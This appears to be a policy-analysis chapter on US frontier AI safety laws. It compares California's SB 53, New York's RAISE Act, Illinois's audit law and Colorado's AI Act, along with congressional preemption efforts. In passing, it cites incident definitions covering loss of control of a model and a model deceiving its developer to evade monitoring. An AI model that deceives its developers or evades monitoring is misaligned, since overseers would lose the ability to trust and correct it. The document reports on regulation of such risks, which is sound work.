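California's SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A covered company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

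A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, whether it uses outside testers, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The company largely chooses the content, but the state can fine it for breaking its own framework.

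All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its intended uses and any restrictions. They have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Companies may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

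Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face the penalty.

A developer can't sensibly confine these duties to users in California. The framework covers the company's models, and a model can behave dangerously inside the company before it has any customers. Large developers must therefore send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A separate version for California would mean training a second model, as with the EU's duties on general-purpose models.

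Moving its head office out of California would not help a developer much either. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that SB 53 has no express territorial limit, although California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. A developer that moved to Texas but kept selling to Californians would probably still have to comply. To avoid the law, it would have to stop selling in California, home to about one in nine Americans.

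SB 53 was also easy to comply with. The legislature noted in the law itself that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently. A company can put the required information in the model card it would have published anyway. The law therefore spread a standard across the country without requiring the leading companies to change much. But a developer can no longer simply drop its framework and must publicly justify any material change to it.

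It is unclear exactly whom the law covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites Epoch AI's estimate that only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, had passed 10²⁶ operations by May 2026. The real number is probably higher, because developers rarely publish their computing figures. Anthropic had no model on that list, yet it published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

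### The warnings about SB 1047

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a much tougher bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. According to CSIS, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Experts told CSIS that European supporters of AI safety rules would have considered the bill too burdensome at the time.

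In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to state senator Scott Wiener that Wiener's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener answered that the bill applied to every company doing business in the state, wherever it had its offices. Moving out of California is different from leaving its market. A founder can move to Austin to escape California's taxes or rents, but a rule that covers every company doing business in California still applies if the founder's company does business there.

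Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Because the bill never became law, nobody can know whether it would have made developers leave.

No large developer is known to have left California over SB 53 in its first eleven months. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, but he blamed a California law about schools and gender identity, and the next month he endorsed SB 1047. The lack of known departures since SB 53 doesn't refute Kwon, because SB 53 requires far less than SB 1047, the bill he opposed.

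Developers also won concessions while SB 53 was still a draft. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower rules and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. CSIS reports that they also added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 and then removed it. AI developers got these changes without having to withdraw anything, whereas home insurers stopped selling in California before the state gave way on prices.

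### How New York came to match California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The version it passed was much stricter than SB 53. According to Cooley, it barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", required an independent audit every year and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

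City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations on the RAISE Act with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators would not accept California's wording (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The compromise replaced much of the bill with California's text but kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026.

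The table compares both versions with SB 53 and with the Illinois law that followed.

| | RAISE as passed (2025) | California, SB 53 | RAISE as amended (2026) | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spent over $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million in total | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | As in California | Much as in California |
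| Independent audit | Every year | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Sources differ |
| Largest penalty per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
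| Start | Replaced before it applied | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, in stages |

Where the laws still differ, a developer can usually satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. Suppose a company discovers on a Monday morning that someone has died after the company lost control of a model, and nobody else is in danger. New York requires a report by Thursday morning, while California allows until the Tuesday two weeks later. The company will send both states the same report by Thursday.

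A developer could have obeyed New York's original ban on risky releases by keeping the model out of the state, as Meta kept its image-reading models out of the EU. When New York dropped the ban and kept the disclosure duties, it removed the provision most likely to make a company withhold a product. According to *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, by the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the earlier version might have created quite different compliance regimes in New York and California.

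The two states' rules could diverge again. New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, has broad power to write further rules, including new reporting requirements. Cooley found no similar power in California's SB 53.

### Illinois and uniformity without a NAIC

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Most of its substance comes from the California and New York laws, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). But it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a duty that California and New York had both dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state law to do so. The law's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), but 15 days according to CSIS.

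Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have set "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers of the most advanced models will operate both there and nationwide. This is the California effect in the payoff model, where all three states add to V and developers don't need a second version.

The states arrived at similar rules without a body like the NAIC to draft a common text, vote on it or penalise states that ignored it. CSIS attributes the similarity to the people involved. Legislators in different states coordinated their bills, the same advocacy groups worked on several of them, and the same few companies commented on all of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio backed SB 1047 and soon afterwards led the group that drafted risk measures for the EU's Code of Practice. CSIS doubts that the EU exported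 its model to the states, noting that the 10²⁶ threshold came from an executive order President Biden signed in 2023.

When states copy each other's laws, the rules spread faster for frontier AI than for insurance because fewer states have to adopt them. If 28 states adopt an insurance model law, insurers in the other 22 may carry on as before. With frontier AI, one large state can set the rule for every developer that wants to sell there, so the second and third state laws mattered mainly for what they added to the first.

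Any single state has a good deal of power to add duties for AI developers. Developers persuaded both California and New York to drop compulsory audits, but Illinois requires them, so a company that sells in all three states will have to pay for an audit anyway. The auditor will examine the same framework that the company publishes on its website for California and New York. In insurance, the NAIC asks states to adopt its model laws with as few changes as possible. Nobody asks this of states that copy California's SB 53, and no committee exists to reconcile the requirements if ten more states each add a slightly different audit.

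So far few states have tried. In October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* named the same three states as having enacted such laws. CSIS describes a Massachusetts bill that closely follows SB 53 and a Michigan bill that would require audits. The Michigan bill would also cover developers that spend as little as $5 million on a model, apparently to include cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek's R1. Utah considered a bill inspired by the California and New York laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

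### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado set out to regulate how companies use AI systems of any size. Its 2024 law covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, health care or a place at a school. Developers and companies using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the companies using them also had to assess their likely impact. Governor Jared Polis signed the law that May despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group.

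Technology companies and their allies warned that businesses would avoid the state. Legislators failed to amend the law in 2025, then delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. After xAI sued in federal court, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer while its replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026). Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

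The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology". It drops the impact assessments and instead requires companies to tell people about automated tools, keep records and respect certain consumer rights when a tool materially influences an important decision. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that it still covers a broad range of businesses. State senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, described the first as "pretty aggressive" and told CBS News (2026) that he might have been ahead of his time.

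Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before any company had to comply with it, so no one can measure the effects of compliance or test the prediction that companies would avoid the state. Some companies may have put off hiring or investing there while they waited for the law to take effect, but nobody has counted them.

The Colorado forecast was more plausible than the one about SB 1047. Colorado has less than 2 percent of the US population, and a company that sells hiring software can switch a feature off for employers there without building a new product. Under the payoff model, many firms would therefore have made a separate version, and some with little business in the state would have left. However, Colorado's insurance regulator imposed its own AI rules on insurers, and no insurer is known to have left over them. Insurers knew that regulator well and needed its licence for all their business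 in the state, so their staying is only modest evidence of what software companies would do.

The threat of exit was only one of several pressures on Colorado's legislature. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes a general worry about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own rules. If Goodwin is right about the EU, Brussels influenced Colorado by relaxing its rules, the reverse of the usual Brussels effect. A bipartisan committee recommended the changes. Legislators had been negotiating the revision for years, so the lawsuit came too late to have started it, but it may have hurried them.

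The life insurers that left Texas in 1907 never got the investment rule repealed, while critics of Colorado's AI law got most of what they wanted without anyone leaving the state.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Supporters of the House's ten-year moratorium on state AI laws shortened it to five years as a compromise, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the budget bill.

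President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order listed disclosure requirements, the core of SB 53, among the rules that deserved scrutiny, according to Bloomberg Government.

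Hochul signed the RAISE Act that same month. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that it was the first major state AI law to pass after the order. Illinois followed seven months later. The order therefore did not stop large states from regulating frontier developers, though it may have made smaller ones more cautious. Such caution could explain Colorado's retreat, but the other explanations are also possible.

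Companies have also sued. Besides its case against Colorado, xAI sued California at the end of December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. *Ross* weakened the argument that a state is regulating business beyond its borders, so such cases depend more on other constitutional claims. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that EPIC has contested every federal move against state laws since the December order and maintains that no president or agency can erase them.

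Congress can override state AI laws, and its members have proposed several ways to do so. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and would turn most of what the three state laws require into federal duties. In July they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

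Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks reworking the June draft in response to comments. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report any critical safety incident to a new senior official at the Commerce Department. The bill would still override some state laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called it "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said that important issues remained. His comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a press release from Trahan's office that collects praise for the bill.

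### Whether a federal law would keep the strict rule

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A patchwork is costly, but the frontier laws are a weak example because a company can comply with all three by adopting a single framework and meeting a 72-hour deadline.

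The stronger argument for a federal law concerns national security. After the government cut off Claude Fable 5 in June, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued that the episode showed why Congress should give the government lawful and transparent powers over dangerous models. A state has no intelligence agencies and cannot negotiate with other countries. Even so, the institute did not want Congress to pass the June draft as written, and favoured a similar law with stronger federal powers and narrower limits on the states.

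Defenders of state laws answer that Congress keeps failing to act. When he signed the Illinois law, Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but were unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). CSIS argues more positively that the states have tested different rules, the heaviest have failed, and Congress can now copy those that companies and legislators have accepted. Because the technology keeps changing, this argument supports state laws even after Congress has something to copy.

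Preemption could spread the strict rule or remove it, depending on what Congress puts in its place. The 2025 moratorium had no federal standard, so it would have removed SB 53's duties and left only developers' own promises. The June draft would have kept most of those duties and required a licensed auditor to check each large developer every six months, compared with every year in Illinois and not at all in California or New York.

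The draft was looser than state law in other places. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike SB 53's, left out a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. The draft gave developers 15 days to report incidents, as California does, rather than New York's 72 hours. Developers would no longer have had to file ownership statements with New York or Illinois. The draft would also have preempted California's law on training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

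If state laws lapse on the day Congress acts but a federal agency needs a year to write its rules and license auditors, developers will have no enforceable duties for that year. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the FRONTIER Act, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Its comment appears in the same press release from Lori Trahan's office. That release probably understates how much critics disliked the rest of the bill.

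Preemption would also stop states from adding to the federal rule. Illinois could no longer restore audits that two larger states had given up, as it can now, and if a later Congress weakened the federal standard, no state could compensate with stricter rules of its own. The three-year limit in the June draft would have reduced this problem, since states could have legislated again when it expired.

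The draft would have left states free to regulate how companies offer and use AI, which is where their rules differ most, as with Colorado's law on automated decisions and the bans on AI therapy. The line between regulating use and regulating development is not always clear, because a law on chatbots may require a developer to train or test a model differently. But a company selling hiring or therapy software would still have faced different rules in each state, while the largest developers, whose obligations were already close to uniform, would have gained a single regulator.

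The New York, Illinois and Colorado laws all take effect on 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends two days later, and any bill it has not passed will lapse.
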